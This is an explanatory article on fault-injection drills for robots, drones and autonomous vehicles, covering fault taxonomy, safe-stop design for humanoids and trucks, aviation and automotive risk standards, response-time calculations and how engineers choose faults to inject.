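# Fault-Injection Drills and Post-Incident Review for Robots and Autonomous Vehicles

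## Faults, failures and what it means to fail safely

A fault-injection drill is a planned exercise in which engineers break part of a robot, drone or self-driving vehicle on purpose to see whether the machine and the people who run it still reach a safe outcome. Engineers use these drills to find weaknesses before they hurt anyone, but drills can miss some. After an accident or near miss, investigators carry out a post-incident review to work out why it happened and what has to change.

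Most established methods come from aviation, the car industry and computing. They are harder to apply to robots and vehicles that run on machine-learned models, partly because engineers cannot predict from a design document how a learned model will respond to a broken sensor, and partly because cutting the power is not a safe way to stop some of these machines.

### From fault to failure

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech treats as near synonyms. The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error.

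A robot arm might be sorting parts beside a worker when a communication breakdown stops new camera images from arriving, and the arm's computer keeps using the last good one. The breakdown is the fault. The error is the computer's outdated information, which places the worker a metre from where she is now. The failure occurs when the arm swings through space that was empty in the old image and strikes her.

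The chain can stop at any link. If the worker has not moved, the old picture is still right and nothing follows. If another part of the system detects that the images have stopped changing, the arm can halt in time. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors are never visible outside the system, because spare components compensate for them or fresh data overwrites them. A fault can also lie dormant for years, like a cracked connector that holds until vibration pulls it open.

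The chain also repeats at each level of a system, because a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. The camera's manufacturer would treat the frozen output as a failure with its own cause, perhaps a software bug, while the arm's builder would treat it as a fault in the camera. Testers can therefore feed the arm an old image without reproducing the bug, and the effect from that point on is the same. The nesting makes investigation harder, because investigators have to decide how far back to trace the chain. The word "adjudged" in the definition reflects that where they stop is a judgement.

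Frozen cameras are a hazard for learned controllers. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. In simulation, the live feed from the robot's wrist camera was replaced with the frame captured when the fault began. For the first 20 control steps, about one second, the robot's commands pointed in almost exactly the normal direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99 to 1.00 (1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one), so an observer would have seen nothing wrong in that time. By steps 50 to 79, the median had fallen to between −0.10 and 0.07.

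### The parts of an embodied AI system

An embodied AI system senses and acts on the physical world through a body. The *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) from Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, describes a typical arrangement. Perception software combines signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a three-dimensional model of the surroundings. A planner then chooses a path, in Aurora's case using both machine learning and fixed rules such as stopping at red lights. A controller translates the path into commands for steering, acceleration and braking, which the actuators (the motors, brakes and steering gear) carry out.

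Robot arms follow the same general outline, but the details differ. *Alpha* (Joy, 2026) describes a simulated system built for fault-injection tests, in which a large language model is the planner. The model receives the positions of some coloured blocks and writes a plan as structured text: move above the block, move down, grip, lift, move to the target, release. Software checks that the text has the required fields, and a control layer converts each target position into joint angles. Joy injects faults at the handovers between these stages, using out-of-date block positions, a grip that slips, targets beyond the arm's reach and plans with missing fields. A vision-language-action model merges perception and planning into one network, which removes some handovers but also removes the written plan that software could check.

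Two further parts matter most when something breaks. The monitor detects the fault, and the fallback is the simpler controller or action that then takes over. Aurora's monitor runs health checks across the whole truck and matches each failed check to a response that engineers chose in advance. Joy's fallback is simple. If the plan fails its text check, the run ends with an empty plan and no bad target reaches the arm. Joy also has software that scans contact forces and positions 240 times a second, though it does this to log dangerous contacts for scoring.

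### Why a robot cannot always switch off

For most factory machinery, the fallback is simple. A protective stop removes power, and the machine coasts or brakes to a harmless standstill. The standards for industrial machines call the immediate removal of power Stop Category 0 and are based on the assumption that a machine without power is safe.

A walking humanoid cannot be made safe just by cutting its power, because it would fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting hole in the standards the "fail-passive gap". The four Siemens engineers built a work cell around a Unitree G1 humanoid, with a light curtain that detects anyone entering, an emergency-stop button and a safety-rated industrial controller that sends the stop command by radio. Existing standards provide a way to calculate how reliable all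 of that equipment is, but there is no such figure for the robot's response to the command. The robot has to stand still and keep its balance, which depends on its own balancing software, and nobody has established how often that software fails dangerously.

Whether a humanoid can stop also depends on what it is doing at that moment. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a fallback that drives the robot to a stable stance with both feet on the ground. They define *V*(*x*) as the probability that the fallback, triggered in state *x*, reaches this stance within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint pushed past its range. A state is stoppable if *V*(*x*) is at least a chosen threshold. The monitor is a neural network that continuously estimates *V*(*x*) and triggers the stop before the robot enters a state from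 which stopping would probably fail. In a fast run or a sharp turn, the robot may already be in such a state, and *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) argues that forcing an upright stop can then be worse than a controlled fall.

Vehicles have a similar problem, since a truck that shuts down at motorway speed comes to rest in a traffic lane. Aurora's trucks instead perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, a set of movements that ends in a low-risk state called a minimal risk condition. After a tyre blowout, the truck should detect the damaged tyre, check the health of its other systems and pull over if and when it safely can. Because even the hard shoulder is a compromise, Aurora sends the truck where possible to a designated stopping place on a side road just off the highway.

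Engineers call a system fail-safe if it moves to a low-risk state when a part breaks, and fail-operational if it keeps working well enough to carry on or finish safely. One machine usually needs both, at different levels. Aurora's truck as a whole is fail-safe, since it abandons the trip and parks. Its steering and brakes have to be fail-operational because the truck needs them to reach the parking place, so Aurora duplicates them, along with power, communication and computing. The humanoid's balancing software also has to be fail-operational, but it has no proven backup.

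### How a drill differs from a performance test

An ordinary performance test measures how often a system completes its task under normal conditions. Joy notes that robot benchmarks overwhelmingly work this way and rarely identify why a run failed. A drill starts with a broken part and tests whether the run ends safely.

*EAST* (2026), a framework for testing robots in simulated replicas of their surroundings, represents a fault injection as *y′* = ω(*y*, θ). Here *y* is what the tester interferes with (an image, an instruction, an object in the scene, a movement command, or the timing of the control loop), ω is the kind of interference, θ holds its settings, and *y′* is what the system receives. For the frozen camera, *y* is the image stream, ω replaces every new frame with one old frame, and θ gives the start time and duration. Together, *y*, ω and θ make up the fault model, the description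 of the fault to inject.

A drill adds an expected response, stopping rules and a score, all written down beforehand. For the sorting arm, the instructions might be to freeze the camera for three seconds while the arm is carrying a part. The arm passes if it stops moving within half a second and keeps hold of the part. A supervisor ends the exercise at once if the arm leaves a marked zone.

A robot can pass a performance test and fail a drill on the same run, or the reverse. In trials on a real arm, Suh and colleagues blacked out the camera that overlooked the scene, and the robot still put its block in the bowl nine times out of ten. In two of those nine runs, it also touched something other than the block. A performance test would count both runs as successes, but a drill counts them as unsafe successes, in which the robot completes the task but breaks a safety requirement. An arm that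 freezes and never finishes fails a performance test but may have done exactly what the drill required.

### Where fault injection comes from

Deliberate fault injection began in dependable computing, and aviation was an early and demanding use. *Software implemented fault tolerance* recounts that in 1973 NASA asked the research institute SRI for an experimental computer that could control the safety-critical functions of aeroplanes. Such a computer must keep working when its own parts fail, and waiting for parts to fail naturally is a slow way to test that.

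*Development and evaluation of a Fault-Tolerant Multiprocessor (FTMP) computer* (Lala and Smith, 1983) describes a large early fault-injection campaign, carried out at the Draper Laboratory for NASA. Lala and Smith forced wrong signals onto the chip pins of one unit of a multiprocessor computer 21,055 times. The computer detected 17,418 of the faults, identified the faulty unit correctly each time, and recovered in a little over a second on average. Lala and Smith estimated that at least 80 percent of the undetected faults were on unused pins, so up to about 700 could have been on pins in use.

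*Abnormal fault-recovery characteristics of the fault-tolerant multiprocessor* reports later tests of the same computer at AIRLAB, a NASA laboratory. The computer shut down a healthy unit instead of the broken one about once in every 500 faults, because design weaknesses let a faulty unit make a working one appear to be the source of the trouble. The clean result in the first campaign therefore held for the faults that Lala and Smith had injected but did not carry over to a new injection method.

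*Hardware Fault Insertion and Instrumentation System* (1986) describes a rig, made for the US Federal Aviation Administration, that automatically inserted preselected faults into flight-control computers at a NASA research centre. Airlines were meanwhile training crews in flight simulators, where an instructor simulated an engine failure and watched how the crew responded. *Fault injection for dependability validation* (Arlat, Aguera and colleagues, 1990) set out a general method for injecting physical faults into prototypes.

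Seven years later, Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer surveyed the many methods by then available in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*. Testers altered voltages at chip pins, bombarded chips with heavy ions, or used software to corrupt memory, and researchers used one French tool in experiments on a computerised railway signalling system. Hsueh and colleagues write that such tests examine whether a system detects a fault, isolates it, reconfigures itself and recovers. They also note a limit that still applies, which is that injection shows how a system responds to a fault but not how often that fault will occur in service.

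The car industry adopted fault injection through functional safety, which aims to keep malfunctions in electronic systems from causing harm. Farooqui and Sangchoolie (2023), in *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems*, note that both IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, recommend fault injection as a way to show that malfunctions will not violate safety requirements. They compare it with formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design behaves correctly. Such proofs usually apply to a simplified model, whereas fault injection can be run on the finished system, though it is impossible to try every fault.

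Cloud computing engineers reached the same idea from a different starting point. Netflix (2011) described Chaos Monkey, a program that switched off the company's own servers at random to make sure it could lose them without customers noticing. The company compared this to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway every Sunday, so that you know the spare is inflated and remember how to fit it. Chaos Monkey ran in the middle of the working day, with engineers standing by.

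The practice became known as chaos engineering. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) defines it as experimenting on a distributed system to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions in production (live use). The paper lists four principles: state a hypothesis about the system's normal behaviour, vary real-world events, experiment in production, and automate the experiments so that they run continuously. Netflix measured normal behaviour by the number of customers who started a video each second. To test whether a minor service matters, engineers make it fail for a small group of users and compare that group's video starts with a control group's.

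Robotics can adopt the hypothesis, the control group and the automation almost unchanged. Experimenting in production is harder to carry over, because for a robot or a truck "production" means a factory floor or a public road with people on it. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025) reviewed the literature and found that even among software teams this principle gets less attention than the others. A Netflix customer whose video fails to start can press play again, but Joy, who applies chaos engineering to robot arms, points out that some physical actions, such as dropping a fragile object, cannot be undone.

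Drills and reviews form a cycle. Engineers drill a machine, repair what the drill exposes and put the machine into operation. Eventually an incident occurs that the drills did not cover. Reviewers trace it to its faults, engineers fix them, and the incident becomes a new drill that tests the fix. Basiri and colleagues recommend past outages as a source of experiments for this reason, and they advise repeating old experiments because every change to a system lowers confidence in earlier results.

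## Deciding how the machine should respond, and how fast

Engineers can agree on whether a machine responded correctly in a drill only if somebody wrote down the right response beforehand. Otherwise, when a delivery robot loses its camera and stops in a doorway, one engineer may see a correct stop and another a blocked fire exit. To define the right responses, engineers list the ways the machine could hurt people, rate how bad each would be, and decide how the machine should respond to each and how quickly.

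### Listing the hazards

A hazard is a state of the whole machine that could lead to harm, such as a robot moving towards a person it cannot detect. Many faults can produce the same hazard (a frozen camera, a crashed program, a loose cable), so the list of hazards stays short even when there are hundreds of possible faults. Analysts working for NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, found 211 potential faults but only five hazards in a generic lane-centring system, which steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane.

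The analysts searched for hazards in two ways. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they listed the system's 24 functions and asked what would follow if each went wrong. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they examined the commands between the driver, the software and the car, and asked when each would be unsafe because it was missing, badly timed, too strong, too weak or held for too long. They found 48 unsafe commands this way. One came from a safety feature that often switches lane-centring systems off when the driver stops paying attention, which can leave nobody steering.

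The two methods led to nearly the same list of hazards. In *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, Becker, Brewer and colleagues used the same two methods on power steering and steer-by-wire. They think the duplication may be worthwhile, because the second method either finds something new or confirms the first one's results.

NHTSA's list, like ISO 26262, covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. It leaves out cases in which every component works but the software misreads the scene, for example because the light is poor. A robot run by a learned model can move towards a person for either reason, so its hazard list needs to cover both.

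### Severity and probability in aviation

Aviation regulators limit how often a failure may happen according to its severity. For large aeroplanes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this through Rule 25.1309, whose current text comes from *System Safety Assessments* (2024) and took effect in September 2024. The FAA's accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives a numerical limit for each level of severity.

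| Severity | Typical effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margin, passengers in distress and possibly injured | about 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margin, crew may be unable to do their job, a few people seriously hurt or killed | about 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) |
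| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | about 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) |

Nobody can confirm the bottom figure by observation, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Manufacturers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. The FAA treats the result as a supplement to engineering judgement, so a design that meets the numbers may still need other evidence in its favour.

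The rule also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Manufacturers have to assume that any one component or connection will break during any flight, and the FAA counts several failures as one if nobody can show that they are independent. If two pumps share a power cable, the loss of both is a single failure. An engineer can test this condition directly in a drill by disconnecting the cable and seeing what happens.

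A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. The FAA calls this a latent failure, and the 2024 revision tightened the limits on it. When two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer has to show that further protection is impractical, that the hidden failures have a combined probability of no more than 1 in 1,000, and that the remaining risk, once a hidden failure is present, is no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Multiplying the two limits gives 10⁻⁸, ten times the 10⁻⁹ ceiling for a catastrophe, so that ceiling applies as well.

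Robot builders can adopt the severity classes and the single-failure condition with little change. The probabilities are harder to adopt because they depend on known failure rates. Nobody has established a failure rate for the humanoid balancing software that the Siemens engineers examined, and most learned controllers probably lack one too.

### Integrity levels for cars

Under ISO 26262, engineers take the fault as given and ask how much harm it could do. They give each hazard three scores:

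- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm.

A look-up table turns the scores into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. When all three scores are at least 1, adding their digits gives the same result as the table, with a total of 10 for D, 9 for C, 8 for B and 7 for A.

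In one of NHTSA's cases, a car travels at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided road, and the lane-centring system fails to steer enough. The car leaves the road and hits something solid. The crash could be fatal (S3), cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in this situation (E4), and an inattentive driver would struggle to recover (C3). These scores add up to 10, so the hazard is rated D. If an attentive driver could easily recover by taking the wheel (C1), the total would be 8 and the rating B.

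The analysts scored each hazard across 48 driving situations and kept its worst rating. Sudden loss of lane centring was rated ASIL B with an attentive driver, and ASIL D, the strictest level, with an inattentive driver or in a car that drives itself. ISO 26262 had no clear guidance on controllability without a driver, and a self-driving car may not have a steering wheel, so the analysts assumed C3, the least controllable class, for these cars throughout.

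The integrity level determines how rigorously developers must design and check the system, including targets for hardware faults that could defeat a safety goal on their own or remain hidden. But it is a poor guide to how carefully to think through a drill's expected response. A fault that is likely to kill, but only in a very rare situation, scores S3, E1 and C3, which add up to 7 and give a rating of A. NHTSA notes that a low rating does not make the hazard less severe.

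### How long the machine has

The machine must detect a fault and respond to it within the fault-tolerant time interval. ISO 26262 defines this interval as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to the possible occurrence of a hazardous event, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024). Monitors must also run often enough to catch faults within that time. Texas Instruments, which makes processors for cars and industrial equipment, tells engineers to match the frequency of their self-checks to the interval, since a check that runs twice a second can leave a fault undetected for half a second.

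A warehouse robot is moving at 1.5 m/s towards a person 2.0 m away, and its brakes slow it at 1.5 m/s². The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which is 2.25 ÷ 3 = 0.75 m. The robot covers the remaining 1.25 m in 0.83 s, so it has to start braking within that time to avoid hitting the person.

If everything works, the robot takes 0.3 s to detect the person and decide to stop. It travels 0.45 m in that time and another 0.75 m while braking, so it stops after 1.20 m, with 0.80 m to spare. If the camera freezes just before the person comes into view, and the monitor takes 0.5 s to detect the freeze, the robot travels a further 0.75 m before the normal 0.3 s of detection and decision begins. It then stops after 1.95 m, 5 cm from the person.

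Five centimetres is too little, because small changes use it up:

- If the monitor takes 0.6 s instead of 0.5 s, the robot is still moving at about 0.55 m/s when it hits the person.
- If a heavy load reduces the braking to 1.2 m/s², the robot needs 2.14 m.
- If the person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, even a healthy robot fails, because the two would cover 2.5 m between them before it came to rest.

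Slowing down gives the machine much more time to respond. For a stationary person, the longest permissible delay is *d*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*), where *d* is the distance, *v* the speed and *a* the deceleration. At 1.0 m/s the delay can be 1.67 s, twice as long as at 1.5 m/s. Slowing to 1.0 m/s is therefore a sensible response when the monitor detects a possible camera fault but has not confirmed it.

The warehouse robot also shows how easily engineers can set the wrong limit. Without braking, it would reach the person after 1.33 s. If an engineer allowed that long for braking to start, the robot would hit the person at full speed. A more cautious engineer might require the robot to be stationary by 1.33 s, which leaves only 0.33 s before braking must start. The robot can actually wait 0.83 s, because it covers less ground as it slows.

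*A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 requires engineers to identify this interval and divide it up but gives them very little guidance on how to do so. Jones and colleagues explain that testers can record exactly when a fault starts but usually judge by eye when the situation became hazardous. They propose a score from 0 to 100, calculated from factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. Engineers choose a threshold for each type of situation, inject the fault and time how long the score takes to cross the threshold. The shortest time for each hazard becomes its interval. Engineers still have to use judgment to set the threshold, but they now write it down so that others can challenge it.

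Well-designed software can respond to a failure very quickly. Sagmeister, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving*, describe the software their team at the Technical University of Munich wrote for a driverless race car. Each part of the software reports its own condition and reports at once if it can no longer produce useful output, so a watchdog does not have to wait for its messages to stop. During a test in Abu Dhabi, the software that reads the car's position and motion sensors crashed. The car could no longer locate itself, so it braked hard with its wheels straight. A programming mistake delayed the response slightly, but the team's data indicate that the brakes would otherwise have come on within about 20 milliseconds of the first failure. At 75 m/s, the speed the software is built for, the car travels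 1.5 m in that time.

People are much slower. NHTSA cites a study in which disengaged drivers needed about 0.7 s to start steering after a warning, and other work in which refocusing on the road took around 10 s. A car at 100 km/h travels 19 m in 0.7 s and about 280 m in 10 s. If the written response is "hand over to the driver", the car has to keep steering itself safely for that whole time.

For the warehouse robot, the finished entry might read: "If the camera freezes, begin braking within 0.6 s, come to rest within 1.65 m and stay there until a supervisor restarts the robot." This leaves 35 cm to spare if the person is standing still. To check it, the testers need to know when the fault began, when the monitor detected it and when the robot came to rest. NHTSA's example requirements for lane centring include a similar log, with the time of detection and the time taken to reach a safe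 state.

### Choosing the response

In ISO 26262, a safe state is any operating mode without unreasonable risk. It can be normal operation, reduced operation or shutdown. The best choice depends on which parts still work, because every response relies on some of them.

| Response | When it fits | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on with limits | A spare has taken over, or the fault matters only in some conditions | Nearly everything, plus a warning to the operator |
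| Slow down | Sensing is late or doubtful | Speed control and some sensing |
| Stop | The machine is stable at rest and nothing is likely to run into it | Brakes |
| Pull over | Stopping on the spot would block traffic or invite a collision | Steering, brakes and a view of the surroundings |
| Hold position | Going limp would let something fall | Mechanical brakes or powered joints; for a drone, its rotors and position sensing |
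| Lower the load | The machine cannot hold an object safely for long | The arm, the gripper and a check that the space below is clear |

The response may have to change as more parts break. In NHTSA's example of a lane-centring system with three redundant elements, the system keeps steering for a set period after one element fails, then hands over to the driver. When two have failed, the car slows and steers to the side of the road. If all three fail, it slows to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights on. Stopping in a live lane is dangerous, but NHTSA's analysts consider it preferable to letting a malfunctioning system continue at full speed.

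A written response should specify when the machine must not use it, even if the response is usually right. Pulling over is the standard fallback for Aurora's trucks, but in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street when it pulled over after a collision. The instructions for pulling over could include "do not move if there may be a person under or against the vehicle". Stopping in place needs conditions too, because Waymo's cars have blocked streets by doing so.

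### When stopping is the wrong answer

For a slow, wheeled warehouse robot, stopping is usually right. It is much less reliable for fast, flying, lifting or balancing machines.

At racing speeds, full braking is not safe in every situation, so Sagmeister and colleagues use three kinds of stop. If the car loses its radio link to the team, it slows to a halt with all its other software still running. If the planner stops producing valid paths, the car brakes as hard as it can along a stored emergency path. If the car loses its control software or its position estimate, it applies a preset brake pressure and straightens the wheels. Each stop relies on less software than the one before, but leaves the car less able to react. While the car follows the stored path, for example, it accepts no new ones and cannot steer around another car.

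Steering sometimes works better than braking alone. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) reports 1,880 simulations of a car facing a collision at a T-junction, with varying speeds, warning times and road grip. Evasive steering avoided the collision in 81 percent of cases and reduced the average impact speed to 9.0 km/h, compared with 18.9 km/h for emergency braking alone. The simulations covered one type of junction, and the method assumes that the car perceives the hazard correctly. Steering is therefore a poor choice if the cameras are faulty, since the car could swerve into something it has not detected.

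An aircraft in flight cannot make itself safe by stopping, so the aviation equivalent of a safe state is continued safe flight and landing. Under the FAA's rules, a large aeroplane must remain controllable even if all its engines fail, and the pilots must be able to land it without exceptional skill or strength. A drone with four rotors has no wings to glide on. If its motors stop at 30 m, it hits the ground about 2.5 s later at roughly 24 m/s, so it has to respond to a fault by hovering, flying back or landing. Hovering uses up the battery, and a drone that has lost satellite positioning may drift with the wind, so a slow descent onto clear ground can be safer.

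If an emergency stop cuts power to a robot arm, brakes in the joints may hold the arm still, but a gripper that relies on electricity or suction can drop its load. A part that falls from 1.2 m lands at nearly 5 m/s. It is better to hold the arm still with the gripper powered and lower the part once the space below is clear. But if the arm has pinned someone against a table, it should release them, because holding position keeps them trapped.

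The current standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, partly addresses these cases. Its first part covers position holding, payload settings, and emergency, protective and normal stops, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements*. The 2025 revision added the requirements for robots that work alongside people, which The Robot Report notes were previously in a separate document. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, reports that the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards in September 2026. Manufacturers who follow a harmonised standard can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers.

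### Standards for robots that balance

A humanoid combines several of these problems, since it can fall, drop what it is carrying and land on someone. ISO has not finished a safety standard for humanoids. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists the one in preparation, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft, which the experts writing it are still reviewing. The draft covers robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged and four-legged robots, as well as wheeled robots that balance.

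ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade body A3, explained the approach at Humanoid TechCon. The industry could not easily agree on what counts as a humanoid, so the group defined the robots by whether they can fall over when they lose power. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it around May 2028.

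Even then, the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and ISO has left the safety of complete installations to a second part. Robots in homes come under a different standard, ISO 13482, which ISO is also revising. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee's criticism that the proposed revision covers hazard identification and risk assessment but sets no limits and proposes no test methods. A team could follow the revision and still have no agreed way to judge a drill.

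Manufacturers are not waiting for standards to be finished. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and that a ministry official expected more than 100,000 for the full year. The mandatory standard that the ministry proposed in December covers ethics, including privacy and emotional dependence on robots. Separate draft guidelines cover test methods and safety governance. Itacanotizie.it's *La Cina studia "100 standard" da applicare alla produzione di robot umanoidi* (2026) reports that these guidelines set 2028 as the target for a coordinated system of standards.

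Until the standards are available, a team that drills a humanoid has to write its own response for each activity. A robot standing still with empty hands can hold its stance. A walking robot should finish its step and settle on both feet. If it is carrying a box, it should keep its grip until steady and then put the box down. The team also has to plan for the stop to fail. A robot 1.7 m tall can strike anything within about 1.7 m of its feet when it topples, and further if it stumbles first, so the clear area around it needs to extend at least that far on every side.

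## Choosing which faults to inject

Even a simple machine can break in more ways than its engineers have time to test. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) considered 41 ways to corrupt the data inside a self-driving car's software at each of the 2,400 camera frames in one simulated drive, for a total of 98,400 possible faults. Each simulation took about nine minutes, so running them all would have taken 615 days.

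Engineers make a workable list of faults by collecting candidates, merging those that seem to have the same effect, and spending their time on the ones most likely to hurt somebody. Merging is riskier than it looks, as Boeing's tests of the 737 MAX show.

### Where the candidates come from

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a machine could fail and work out how each failure would affect the whole machine. The sensor that measures a warehouse robot's wheel speed could go silent, stick at its last value or read low. If it reads 20 percent low, the robot speeds up to 1.9 m/s while its computer registers 1.5 m/s, and it needs 1.17 m to stop instead of 0.75 m.

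Many teams rank the results by multiplying three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The product can be misleading because a fault that could kill someone (10) but seldom happens (2) and is moderately hard to detect (5) scores 100, the same as a nuisance rated 4, 5 and 5. Sorting by severity first is safer when choosing drills.

An FMEA considers one part at a time, so it tends to miss combinations. A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from a hazard through its possible causes down to individual parts. Suppose the warehouse robot has a laser scanner as well as a camera, and misses a person only if it gets no data from either. Each sensor fails about once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about 1 in 100 million. But both sensors send their data through one network switch, which fails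 about once in a million hours. A switch failure is therefore about a hundred times more likely than a double sensor failure, and it should come first on the list of drills.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which NHTSA's analysts used to find unsafe steering commands, adds cases in which nothing has broken. *RL-STPA* (2026) sets out STPA's five steps: define the losses to prevent, draw the control structure, identify unsafe commands, work out why each might occur, and write requirements that prevent them. The causes found in the fourth step are candidates for injection. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a care robot, also lists human-side causes, such as missing, late or unclear information and a mistaken idea of what the robot is doing. A tester could inject late information by delaying the robot's status light by two seconds.

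Service records show which parts break. Angle-of-attack sensors, mounted near an aircraft's nose, measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of these sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. Bloomberg counted at least 140 cases since the early 1990s of ground equipment or birds damaging them on American aircraft. Anyone choosing faults from those records would have put a failed angle-of-attack sensor near the top of the list. A new type of robot has no such history, so its engineers have to use records from machines with similar parts.

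Past accidents can suggest faults to inject even when no part failed. Jha and colleagues describe a fatal Tesla crash in which the car ahead changed lanes, the Autopilot driver-assistance system accelerated, and the car recognised another vehicle in front too late. The cause was a design problem, but a computing fault that delayed recognition at that moment could have had the same result. A drill could therefore delay detection of whatever comes into view when the car ahead moves away.

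Engineers then merge candidates that have the same effect. A loose cable, a crashed program and an overheated chip can all freeze a camera's picture, so one freeze test might cover all three, but only if their other effects also match. If the loose cable also carries power to a warning light, it needs its own test.

### Writing the fault model

A fault model needs at least a type, a location and a time, which *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) lists as the three attributes for automotive tests. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, use five: the fault's type, activation condition, duration, severity and expected hazard. Recording the expected hazard links each fault to the hazard list and makes pointless tests easier to spot.

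The table gives common fault models for the warehouse robot.

| Location | Fault | What happens | What the tester sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Blackout | The camera image turns black or stops arriving | Duration, share of the image |
| Sensor | Freeze | The last image keeps arriving as if it were new | Duration |
| Sensor | Drift | The measured position creeps away from the true one | Rate and direction |
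| Sensor | Noise | Random errors make the edges of objects jump about | Size and frequency |
| Sensor | Delay | People appear where they were a moment ago | Length, constant or varying |
| Computer | Bit flip | A stored 0 becomes a 1 and changes a number | Which value, which bit |
| Computer | Crash | A program stops and sends nothing | Which program, whether it restarts |
| Computer | Overload | Programs still run but miss their deadlines | Processor load, duration |
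| Communication | Lost, late, repeated or altered message | A stop command arrives half a second late, or never | Share of messages, delay |
| Actuator | Stuck, weak or runaway part | A brake gives half its force, or a wheel keeps turning | Remaining force, which wheel |
| Planner output | Well-formed but wrong plan | The route crosses a closed aisle | Size and place of the error |
| Instruction | Wrong, vague or contradictory request | A worker asks for shelf 12 but means shelf 21 | Wording, moment |

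EAST, the framework for testing robots in simulated replicas of their surroundings, has its own fault operators, which cover many of the same faults.

Small errors are often harder to catch than large ones. A black image is easy to detect, but a monitor that looks for sudden jumps of 10 cm will miss a position sensor that drifts by 1 cm per second and reports ten times a second. Each reading differs from the last by only 1 mm, yet after a minute the robot is 60 cm from its estimated position. Jha and colleagues only doubled or halved the speeds and positions they corrupted, because the software might have recognised a larger error as a fault.

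Bit flips, by contrast, rarely had much effect. Jha and colleagues flipped bits in the graphics processor during 2,400 simulated drives with NVIDIA's driving software. About 1.9 percent of the flips changed a steering, throttle or brake command, and 7.35 percent made the software crash or hang. None led to a hazard, but the team assumed, without testing it, that a backup would take over after a software crash. Bit flips can matter in service. Airbus suspected solar radiation, which can flip bits, after an A320 pitched down unexpectedly in October 2025.

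Physical damage to a sensor takes more work to model. Tian, Ding and colleagues, in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used an FMEA to go through the components of cameras and lidars, and arrived at 16 camera faults and eight lidar faults. They then wrote a formula for each. For raindrops on a lens, the brightness of a pixel becomes

*I*ᵣ = (1 − *L*) · *I* + *L* · (*t* · *I* + (1 − *t*) · *N*)

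where *I* is the original brightness, *L* is 1 inside a streak of rain and 0 elsewhere, *t* is the transparency of the streak and *N* is random noise. A pixel of brightness 200 under a streak with *t* = 0.6 and *N* = 50 falls to 140. Outside the streaks nothing changes.

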